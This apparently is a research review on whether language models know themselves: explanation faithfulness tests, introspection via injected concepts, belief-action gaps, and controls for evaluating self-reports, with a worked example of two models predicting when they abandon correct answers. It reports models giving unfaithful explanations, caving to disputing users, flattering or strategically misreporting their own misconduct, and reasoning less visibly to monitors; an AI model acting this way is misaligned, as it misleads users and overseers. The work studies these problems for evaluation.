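Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict its behavior. They wanted a test that would keep working as models improve. Older tests try to trick a model with a misleading hint or catch it making a reasoning error, and they detect less as models get stronger. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

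Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a related question. It predicts how the first model will answer the related question.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the related question, and the researchers score both predictions.

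The questions came from seven datasets on topics including diabetes diagnosis, whether employees will leave their jobs, and whom a self-driving car should spare. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. For most of the datasets, both questions described real cases, whereas earlier tests often inserted random words or produced medically implausible patients. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and averaged the results over five predictors.

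Their score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, its errors fall from 20 in 100 to 14. The gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, meaning that the explanations removed 30% of the errors. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected nine errors and caused three new ones.

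Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%. These gains amounted to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Larger Qwen 3 models explained themselves better than smaller ones, but the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models showed no such trend. The gain also depended on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas.

Random variation in a model's answers also limits the gain. Mayne and colleagues estimated the maximum gain possible given this variation by having two models answer repeatedly. Qwen3-32B reached a gain of 36% out of a possible 78%, and Gemma-3-27B reached 35% out of 91%, so random variation explains less than half of the shortfall.

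### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Across the ten models they list results for, this happened in 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (the smallest Qwen 3) of cases. Explanations help on average, but a user who relies on them would still be wrong in a noticeable minority of cases.

In one of the dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its stated reason was that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

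The first choice fits the stated principle, but the second violates it. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices. Each model answered each question only once, so the inconsistency could be random variation, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair of questions.

Mayne and colleagues found little evidence that models hide socially unacceptable reasons. The changes between two questions that made a misleading explanation more likely mostly involved ordinary features. For predictions of income, changes in education or occupation raised the risk, while changes in sex, race or age did not. Most misleading explanations may therefore come from the difficulty of putting a complicated judgment into words. However, none of the tasks gave the models a clear incentive to conceal anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how their results relate to settings where models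 have one.

### Swapping explanations

An explanation might help the predictor simply because it is sensible. The predictor can learn which symptoms matter from any competent account of why a patient probably has heart disease, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The replacement always came from a different model family, and the predictors belonged to neither family.

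| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, and none of the confidence intervals included zero. But the differences are measured in points of gain, not accuracy. If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations, an advantage of 4.3 points means less than one more correct prediction in 100.

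The other model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, although that model had only one answer from the first model to work from. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's observers could reproduce the subjects' accounts from a one-line description. Most of the usefulness of these explanations therefore comes from knowledge that another capable model also has.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining few points to self-knowledge that outsiders lack. Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which the other model never saw. This can't account for all of it, because the Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage, although it was the smallest. In some runs, the models also gave the explanation before the answer, so the explanation could have influenced the answer it was supposed to explain.

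Similarity is harder to rule out. Suppose two models both conclude that a patient has heart disease, but one generally treats age as the most important factor and the other chest pain. When asked to explain, each states what it considers important in heart disease. The first model's explanation will predict that model's later answers better, because the same medical beliefs would shape both its answers and its explanations. This would happen even if the model did nothing to find out what had determined this particular answer.

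On this reading, the explanations still contain something specific to the model that could not come from general knowledge of AI assistants. Whether that counts as privileged access depends on how one defines the term. Comparing the model with nearly identical ones, as Song and colleagues did, would help here too. Mayne and colleagues excluded explanations from models in the same family, so the remaining models were less similar to the one being explained, which favours the model's own explanation.

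### Human readers

The predictors in these experiments were language models, and people seem to benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, introduced as a "robot", would answer yes/no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question, such as "Do all birds fly?", and predicted its answer to a variation, such as "Do some birds fly?" They made predictions with and without GPT-4's explanation.

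| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by two points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. The gain would be about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. Confidence rose far more, so the explanations mainly made people surer of their predictions.

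The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed, they had to guess. Sometimes a plausible detail misled them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, inferred that the robot would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

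Hong and Roth also used language models as judges. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. These figures are only roughly comparable with those for people, because they cover three explained models and many more questions, and the judges could decline to guess. On the questions that the volunteers answered, a language model made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, which is not far above chance when there are two possible answers. An explanation that helps an AI monitor predict another model may therefore be of little help to a human user.

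Hong and Roth point out that an explanation can improve predictions and still be an after-the-fact rationalisation, and they do not claim that the explanations are faithful.

### What an agent reports and what it does

An agent can also describe its situation correctly and then act as if the description were false. Kang and colleagues' models occasionally broke promises under pressure, but in this case the agent has no reason to act against what it reports.

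In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a simple maze. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It saw a map, reasoned in writing and then moved one cell at a time. The researchers knew the best moves in every situation, so they could check whether a poor move came from a wrong belief or from a failure to act on a correct one.

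Probes trained on the model's activations were used to estimate its beliefs about its position, whether it had the key, and whether it had opened the door. Its preferences were inferred from the moves it usually made. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model chose, both calculated from these beliefs and preferences.

Suppose the probes assign a 75% probability to the model being in cell A and 25% to it being in cell B. Moving right is worth 4 points from A and nothing from B, while moving up is worth 2 points from either. The expected value is therefore 3 points for moving right and 2 for moving up. If the model moves up, the gap is 1 point.

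Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning and 0.27 when it reasoned first. The probes read the model's position less accurately after the reasoning than before it, so the better moves did not seem to come from a more accurate belief about where it was. Some of the gap is probably error in the estimates used to calculate it, because after reasoning, the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

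Okcu and colleagues separately analysed what the model said about the maze, asking it questions such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. In three cases where the model had walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how common this is. The model answered these questions in a separate run, so it may have worked out something then that played no part in the original decision.

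A larger analysis supports the same conclusion. While the model reasoned, the researchers repeatedly made it name a move and answer six questions about its situation. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six reports changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six reports stayed correct in 66 of them. An evaluator who tested only the reports would have missed these 66 failures.

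The written reasoning influenced the moves. When Okcu and colleagues combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that the borrowed reasoning had originally led to, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for that map. Adding a single sentence in favour of the model's second choice often changed its preference.

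Yet the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model later announced its choice, it did so a median of 523 tokens after the preference had settled. Reasons that appear only in the second half therefore cannot explain how the model first arrived at its choice, though they may have helped it stick with that choice.

Other decisions may leave no written reasons to examine. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

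## Whether self-knowledge requires access that outsiders lack

When a model leaves no written reasoning, an evaluator may have to rely on the model's own account of how it reached an answer. This account would be most valuable if the model had privileged access, meaning it could learn things about itself that an equally informed outsider could not. Researchers disagree about whether a model needs privileged access to know itself.

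Much of the disagreement is about the word "introspection", which roughly means finding out about one's own states from within. Three definitions ask progressively more of a model:

- The causal standard requires a report to describe an internal state accurately, and requires that state to have helped cause the report. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed it in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*
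- The advantage standard also requires the process behind the report to be more reliable than any process that a third party could use at the same or lower computational cost. It comes from Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*.
- The monitoring standard requires privileged access and a separate process that represents the model's other states, instead of merely using them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel defend it in *Can LLMs Introspect?*

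The advantage standard resembles Nisbett and Wilson's rule that a person's report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what observers can manage. The condition about compute makes the standard less strict than it sounds, but also less stable. Suppose a model predicts its own refusals with 85% accuracy in one short query, and another model predicts them with 75% accuracy. A researcher could do better by running the first model 100 times, but that takes more compute, so the self-prediction still counts as introspection. If someone then builds a classifier that reaches 90% with the same compute as the short query, the self-prediction no longer counts, although the model hasn't changed.

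The monitoring standard is based on the observation that everything a language model does uses its internal states. When a model decides whether a film review is positive, it uses internal representations of sentiment, but nobody would call this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare introspection to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. Reflection lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, in addition to using the values themselves as an ordinary program does.

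### The temperature experiment

Sampling temperature shows how the causal and advantage standards differ. A model has no direct access to this setting, but it can read the text the setting helped produce.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether the model's temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the sentence, which led to the answer, so they consider this a minimal case of introspection. They offered it as an illustration and did not measure how often the model was right.

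They reject a report that sounds much more introspective. When Gemini 1.5 Pro described how it had written a poem, it said it had read the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have done this, and was most likely imitating the way people describe writing.

Song and colleagues object that the causal standard is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then reports having a fever, the report is accurate and was caused by the fever, but the person learned of the fever from the thermometer, just as the experimenter did.

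Song and colleagues tested what the temperature reports depend on by having four GPT and Gemini models write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature. In a second study, other models judged the temperature from the same sentences. The models that had written the sentences did no better than these outsiders, and neither group beat chance.

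Most of these reports also fail the causal standard, because it requires accuracy. The two standards lead to different results only when the text reveals the temperature, as in the Gemini examples, where any reader could have drawn the same conclusion.

One of the comparisons also put the models at a disadvantage, because they judged themselves at the temperature under test, which made their answers partly random at high settings, while the outsiders answered at temperature 0. When Song and colleagues also had each model judge its own sentences at temperature 0, it still had no advantage.

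A model could in principle have had an advantage over outsiders. When it rereads its own sentence, it recomputes the probability it assigned to each word, so it could detect that the sentence contains many words it would rarely produce. An outsider would have to guess those probabilities.

### Injected concepts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report a state that does not show in the text, by creating such a state artificially. The main experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* had four steps:

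1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. This gave a vector for the concept of bread.
2. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its neural network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations while it answered.
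4. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and reported an injected thought before mentioning the word.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never reported one. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to meet four criteria. It must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. These two criteria are close to the causal standard. The third, internality, requires the state to influence the report without passing through the model's earlier output, which excludes the temperature reports. The fourth, metacognitive representation, requires the model to have registered the state before reporting it. If an injected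 vector makes a model more likely to say "love", the model may answer "I am thinking about love" without having registered the thought beforehand. Lindsey asked whether the model noticed anything unexpected because a "yes" requires a step beyond being more likely to say the injected word, but acknowledges that the experiments do not directly show metacognitive representations.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's turn and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on something other than the text.

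Whether detecting an injection meets the advantage standard depends on what the outsider is allowed to see. Nobody could tell from the prompt alone that an injection had taken place, but a researcher who can read the activations might detect it easily. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining strict privileged access relative to an outsider who knows only the model's input and output texts.

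They used this definition to test whether models can control their internal states. Four open models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 rounds and received a score after each round based on their activations. In one version, the score rose when a probe classified the activations as more positive in sentiment. The text stayed the same and the prompt did not explain the score, so a model could raise it only by changing its activations. On the sentiment task, the activations drifted towards positive even when the score rewarded negativity or was random. Some settings showed statistically significant control, but the effects were small and inconsistent. This is only indirect evidence about self-knowledge, because a model might know about a state it can't change.

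### What the models may be detecting

In Lindsey's main experiment, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they manipulated the prompt instead of the activations, using lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi." They used open models because they could not test Lindsey's Claude models.

When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern but also classified many manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. This mistake is understandable, because the models had no way to report a manipulated prompt and the prompt had made them think about sushi. When Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered "nothing".

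So these models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. This does not show that the models lack self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues concede that a system could monitor its states without identifying their source, and could also identify the source of a disturbance without monitoring itself.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave sentences one of two labels based on a model's activations. After seeing labelled examples, the model could label new sentences, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on representations of the words taken before the model's first layer, and these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When Singh and colleagues instead based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in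 the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

The same problem affected a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models had to choose which of three levels described how strongly they internally represented a fact that the prompt contradicted. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 57% respectively. In both experiments, the researchers derived the labels from hidden states, but an outsider could have predicted them from the input.

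Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often detect an injection without identifying the concept. They injected 821 concepts into two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent answers but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

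Injections also made Qwen say "yes" to questions whose correct answer was "no". At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. At one of the layers where these rates differed, it still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real signal remains. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

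### Inside the detector

Uzay Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind these reports in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, published in March 2026. In Gemma3-27B, they found components they call gates, which make the model answer "no" by default when asked whether it detects an injected thought. An injected vector activates many other components, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates.

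To check this, Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their normal levels during injections, which lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their suppressed levels without an injection, the model reported one up to 25% of the time. Naming the concept relied on largely different components in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection but misidentify the concept.

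Models that had only been pretrained lacked the ability. It appeared when developers trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Later training may also hide it. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

The study makes it much harder to dismiss the reports as a general tendency to say "yes" or as a way to bring up the injected concept. But Macar and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism operates outside this artificial setting, and they find it difficult to say how genuine introspection would differ from a simulation of it.

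It is also unclear whether the mechanism meets the monitoring standard. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The rule could be very accurate without representing anything as its own state, and the evidence carriers and gates could be an elaborate version of it. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where in the text the model locates it, and argues that these components support a functional form of metacognition.

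Some evidence suggests that such mechanisms do more than detect artificial disturbances. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that components that detect anomalies also help a model report signals that arise in its own processing. The models were fine-tuned for the task, so the finding does not show that ordinary models use these components this way.

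### The argument for requiring privileged access

Song and colleagues defend their requirement as part of a definition of introspection. Extended to self-knowledge in general, the argument goes like this:

1. Knowing oneself is different from knowing about a person or system that happens to be oneself.
2. The difference lies in how one finds out.
3. If an outsider could find out just as reliably and cheaply from the same evidence, then one has found out in the way an outsider would.
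4. Knowledge gained in that way is therefore not self-knowledge.
5. So self-knowledge requires access that outsiders lack.

Hunger illustrates the second premise. As Aoki and colleagues point out, people know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while everyone else has to rely on facial expressions, measurements or what the person tells them. The thermometer example supports the third premise. Song and colleagues also give a practical reason for their requirement, which is that an external evaluator's judgment could replace a self-report that has no advantage over it.

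The philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected the second premise. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that people learn about themselves in much the same way as they learn about others, although they usually have more evidence about themselves. Peter Carruthers developed a modern version of this view in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), arguing that people use the same kind of inference to attribute thoughts to themselves and to others. Comșa and Shanahan model their causal standard on accounts like these.

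On this inferential view, self-knowledge is knowledge about oneself, however one comes by it. Suppose someone goes through a year of their bank statements and realises that they spend a fifth of their income in restaurants. They have gained self-knowledge, even though their accountant could have learned the same fact from the same statements.

The inferential view is much more convincing for dispositions than for hunger or pain, which people don't seem to infer from evidence. For example, people can't feel how often they interrupt others. They have to judge from the conversations they remember, and the people they interrupted may have a more accurate count.

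Alex Byrne's account of self-knowledge, which Singh and colleagues group with the inferential view, shows that people can have an advantage over outsiders without looking inward. A person can find out whether they believe it will rain by looking at the sky and considering whether it will. Somebody else who looks at the sky learns about the weather, but not what that person believes. A model does something similar when it predicts its success on an exam question by starting to solve it.

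The second premise is therefore plausible for some momentary states but false for dispositions. The argument gives a reason to require privileged access for introspection, but not for self-knowledge in general.

### A model that reads its own logs

Suppose a company lets its assistant search records of its past conversations. A user asks how often it gives in when somebody disputes one of its correct answers. The assistant finds 800 such disputes, counts 240 in which it gave in, and reports a rate of 30%.

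The report counts as self-knowledge because it is correct and would have been different if the model had behaved differently. The assistant also reports its rate far more accurately than most of the models that Blandfort and Pawar questioned.

A self-report based on a count from the model's own logs is not introspection by the advantage standard, because anyone with the logs could do the same count. An outsider might even do it better, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when it predicted other models' behaviour from their records. Lindsey's internality criterion also excludes the report, although Lindsey calls the ability to learn about oneself from one's own outputs important and useful in practice.

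It is less clear whether the model's report meets the causal standard. The logs link the model's past behaviour to its report, much as the elephant sentence linked the temperature to Gemini's answer. But Comșa and Shanahan worry about reports that rely on earlier turns of a conversation, because any model could receive another model's history and continue as if that history were its own. They therefore had Gemini write the sentence and judge it within a single response.

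This worry matters in practice because, if the company accidentally gave the assistant another model's logs, the assistant would confidently report that model's rate as its own. It would make the same mistake after an update, because the logs would still describe the previous version. A model that predicted its behaviour by self-simulation would not make these mistakes. However, people can also be given the wrong medical file, and they can still learn about themselves from the right one. Records give a model knowledge of itself to the extent that they match the version now running.

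### The standard each use requires

A model does not need privileged access to itself if the only goal is to forecast its behaviour. Either it or another model can make a good forecast by reading its logs. Even the causal standard matters only when training has made the model unusual or has recently changed its behaviour, because otherwise generic knowledge is enough.

Auditing a particular model calls for the advantage standard, because an auditor may be looking for a hidden behaviour that other models lack and that has not yet appeared in any log. The condition about resources is odd in a definition of a mental capacity, but it suits auditing because the auditor has to decide whether to spend limited time questioning the model or using another tool. Comparisons with near-twins, questions about AI assistants in general and swapped explanations help to show whether the model's answers add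 information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. An auditor also has to consider whether a model with such access would report honestly.

Claims about inner states, such as "I noticed an unexpected thought" or "I feel unsure", must meet the monitoring standard if they are meant to say that the model observed the state. Accurate answers are not enough, because a simple detector could produce them too. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise argues that introspection is often hard to establish from behavioural accuracy alone and that researchers need evidence about the mechanism. Even a model that met this standard might not have any experiences. Lindsey does not address that question,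 and Macar and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of consciousness.

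## When to measure and report these capacities separately

Evaluators need to find out why a model's statements match its behaviour only if the reason could change what they conclude from the match. The statements might have come from generic knowledge, or they might have influenced the behaviour.

### When one score is enough

Suppose a publisher uses a model to translate manuals and wants to know which passages an editor should check. If the passages the model flags contain most of its errors, the publisher has what it needs, even if any competent model would have flagged the same passages. Zeng and colleagues use a similar standard in their benchmark. A model succeeds if its report agrees with its behaviour, whether the report is based on internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models.

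A combined score still has to account for the base rate. Zeng and colleagues do this by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor, which uses how often the model does something but no information about individual cases. If an edit to the prompt changes a model's answer only 5% of the time, a model that predicts its own changes with 96% accuracy gets a skill score of 0.01, because always predicting "no change" would be right in 95% of cases.

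The forecasts should also improve the work they are used for. In preliminary tests on red-teaming and prompt-writing, Zeng and colleagues found that self-reports supplied some useful hypotheses but had small effects. The publisher has to test the forecasts again if it replaces or retrains the model, because forecasts based on generic knowledge may stay the same while the model's behaviour changes.

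### Conclusions about one model

Evaluators need to separate self-knowledge from generic knowledge when they want to draw a conclusion about a particular model, such as that a new version is less likely to leak documents than the old one. Otherwise, the old version might have given the same answer. Evaluators should ask the model the same questions about a capable AI assistant in general, and have other models predict its behaviour from the same information.

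Using both controls is best because they have different weaknesses. A model may answer the general question by imagining what it would do itself, which makes generic knowledge look more useful than it is. An outside model may do well only because it reads the questions more carefully. Naphade and colleagues say that current evaluations often fail to distinguish metacognition from general world knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar report that most of their positive correlations failed at least one of their controls.

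The evaluator should also report how much the models' behaviour differs, and should not interpret a null result as a lack of self-knowledge when the models all behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar exclude results that are too noisy or too constant, judging only by the measured behaviour, so the exclusions can't favour one method of predicting it.

### Statements and training that alter the behaviour

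If a model's statement was in the context during the behaviour, agreement between the two only supports conclusions about conversations that contain such a statement. In the experiment by Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, for instance, the match for sycophancy disappeared when the statement and the behaviour came from separate conversations. For an agent that always writes a plan before it acts, however, a shared conversation is the realistic test. The evaluator should measure agreement in both shared and separate conversations and explain which setup resembles the intended use.

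After any training that affects a model's statements about itself or its behaviour, the evaluator should measure both again, because training one can change the other. This change is sometimes too small to matter. Zeng and colleagues mostly trained models on labels computed from the untrained version, because recomputing them after every update would have taken a lot of computation. They tested this shortcut by periodically recomputing the labels and found no significant difference. But they still scored each trained model against its own new behaviour.

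### From single outputs to tendencies

A model can learn to predict its individual replies without getting better at describing its general behaviour, so correct forecasts of single outputs don't justify a claim that it knows its tendencies. To claim that a model knows how often it does something, an evaluator has to ask it for the rate and then measure the actual rate.

Measuring how often a model does something takes more trials than people may expect. Suppose a model says that it never deletes files without permission, and it deletes none in 20 test tasks. If it actually did so in 14% of tasks, it would still have about a 5% chance of deleting none in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out rates above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 tasks without a deletion. Evaluators should therefore report the number of trials, and a noise ceiling if they compare rates across situations.

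### Reasons to give a flattering answer

A model may have a reason to flatter itself if the question is about its own misconduct, or if it has been told that its answers will affect whether a company deploys it. In that case the evaluator should report separately how well the model ranks situations and how far its estimates are too high or too low. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases in three situations:

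| Estimates | Correlation | Average size of error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 1.00 | 10 points | −10 points |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | undefined | 6.7 points | 0 |

The constant estimate has the smaller average error, but it doesn't help anybody find the riskiest situation. The flattering estimates do, and a developer who knows the bias can correct it by adding ten points to each.

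Evaluators can also try to make it easier for a model to admit to a behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, so that no answer required admitting to a particular rate. The answers had an average correlation of +0.22 with measured behaviour, compared with +0.04 for direct self-reports. On the test of forbidden tool use, the figures were +0.21 and 0.00. The correlations may have been higher because the models denied less, or because comparisons are easier than estimates.

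Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, a method survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. Respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones, and the researchers compare the totals for lists with and without the embarrassing statement. Where direct questions had failed, the list experiment also found nothing. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they could not fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

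### Minimum controls for each claim

Every claim in this table that a model knows or predicts something also requires a comparison with the base rate.

| Claim | Minimum control | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model's statements help to forecast its behaviour | Base rate | Always giving the most common answer does as well |
| The statements are about this model, not AI assistants in general | Generic-subject question | Answers about a typical assistant do as well |
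| The model knows something that outsiders don't | Observer comparison with equal information | Another model predicts the behaviour as well |
| The statements describe what the model would do anyway | Session separation | The match disappears in separate conversations |
| The model still describes itself correctly after an update | Re-measurement of statements and behaviour after training | The statements fit the old behaviour better |
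| The model knows how often it does something | Rates measured over many trials, with a noise ceiling | Its estimates don't rise and fall with the rates |
| The model lacks self-knowledge | Noise ceiling and a check that models differ | There was little for the model to know |
| The model can tell which of its answers are wrong | Base rate, plus discrimination reported separately from calibration | Its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers |
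| The stated reason caused the answer | Changing the supposed cause in repeated separate runs | The answer stays the same, or a factor that the model denied changes it |

### A worked evaluation

Suppose the operators of a tax advice line are choosing between two models, Alder and Birch. Callers often dispute correct answers, so the evaluators want to know whether each model can predict when it will abandon a correct answer.

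They select 200 tax questions that both models answer correctly, 20 on each of ten topics. After each answer, they ask the model whether it would keep the answer if the caller insisted on a particular alternative. In the same conversation, the caller then insists on it. Both models happen to produce the same results:

| | Keeps its answer | Gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Says it would keep it | 105 | 15 |
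| Says it would give in | 15 | 65 |

The statement matches the behaviour in 170 of 200 cases, or 85%. Both models beat the 60% accuracy of always predicting "I would keep it" by 25 percentage points, with a kappa of 0.69.

The evaluators then repeat the disputes in new conversations, without asking the models anything about themselves, and compare the results with the original statements.

| | Alder keeps | Alder gives in | Birch keeps | Birch gives in |
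|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said it would keep its answer | 103 | 17 | 74 | 46 |
| Said it would give in | 17 | 63 | 46 | 34 |

Alder's statements still match its behaviour in 166 cases (83%), but Birch's match in only 108 (54%), close to the 52% expected by chance. Birch keeps its answer as often as before, but in different cases.

Random variation might explain Birch's result, so the evaluators run each dispute 20 more times. They also write the statements themselves, giving each model both "I would keep it" and "I would give in" for every question. Finally, they ask both models about a typical AI assistant and have five outside models predict the behaviour from the same questions and objections.

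| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Match in the same conversation | 85% | 85% |
| Match in separate conversations | 83% | 54% |
| Best possible forecast, given random variation | 90% | 89% |
| Keeps its answer after a planted "I would keep it" | 61% | 88% |
| Keeps its answer after a planted "I would give in" | 58% | 19% |
| Its answers about a typical assistant, scored against its own behaviour | 63% | 56% |
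| Best outside model | 70% | 66% |

Birch follows whatever statement is in its context, even a planted one that it did not write. Alder hardly reacts to planted statements, and it predicts its own behavior better than any other predictor does. The next-best predictor is a sibling trained from the same base model. Alder was right and the sibling wrong in 38 cases, and the reverse happened in 12, which gives Alder an advantage of 13 points (confidence interval 6 to 20).

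To check that Alder's statements depend on its behaviour, the evaluators fine-tune a copy of each model on examples of giving in to callers about VAT. The examples contain no questions about the models themselves. The evaluators then use 100 new VAT questions:

| | Alder before | Alder after | Birch before | Birch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer | 61 | 22 | 60 | 24 |
| Says it would keep its answer | 63 | 29 | 59 | 57 |
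| Says a typical assistant would | 66 | 62 | 64 | 63 |

Alder's statements about itself follow its new behaviour, while its statements about a typical assistant barely change. Birch's statements don't follow its behaviour at all.

The evaluators also ask Alder how often it gives in on each of the ten topics. Its estimates correlate with the measured rates at +0.15, but the interval, from −0.53 to +0.71, is too wide to support any conclusion.

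Their report could read as follows:

> In separate conversations, Alder correctly predicted its reaction to 83% of 200 disputes (95% interval 77% to 88%). Always predicting that it would keep its answer would have been right 60% of the time, and the best outside model was right 70% of the time. Random variation limits any forecaster to about 90%. When fine-tuning changed Alder's reactions, its predictions changed too. Alder therefore has some knowledge of how it reacts to individual disputes. It may get this knowledge by internally simulating its reaction, but the evaluation did not test this. The evaluation also can't show whether Alder knows which topics it gives in on most often. Birch's predictions matched its behaviour 54% of the time (47% to 61%) when the two were in separate conversations, which is about as often as chance. They matched 85% of the time when both were in the same conversation,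 because Birch tends to act on any statement already in the conversation. The advice line should use test results or another model's forecasts to judge how Birch will treat callers.

### System cards in 2026

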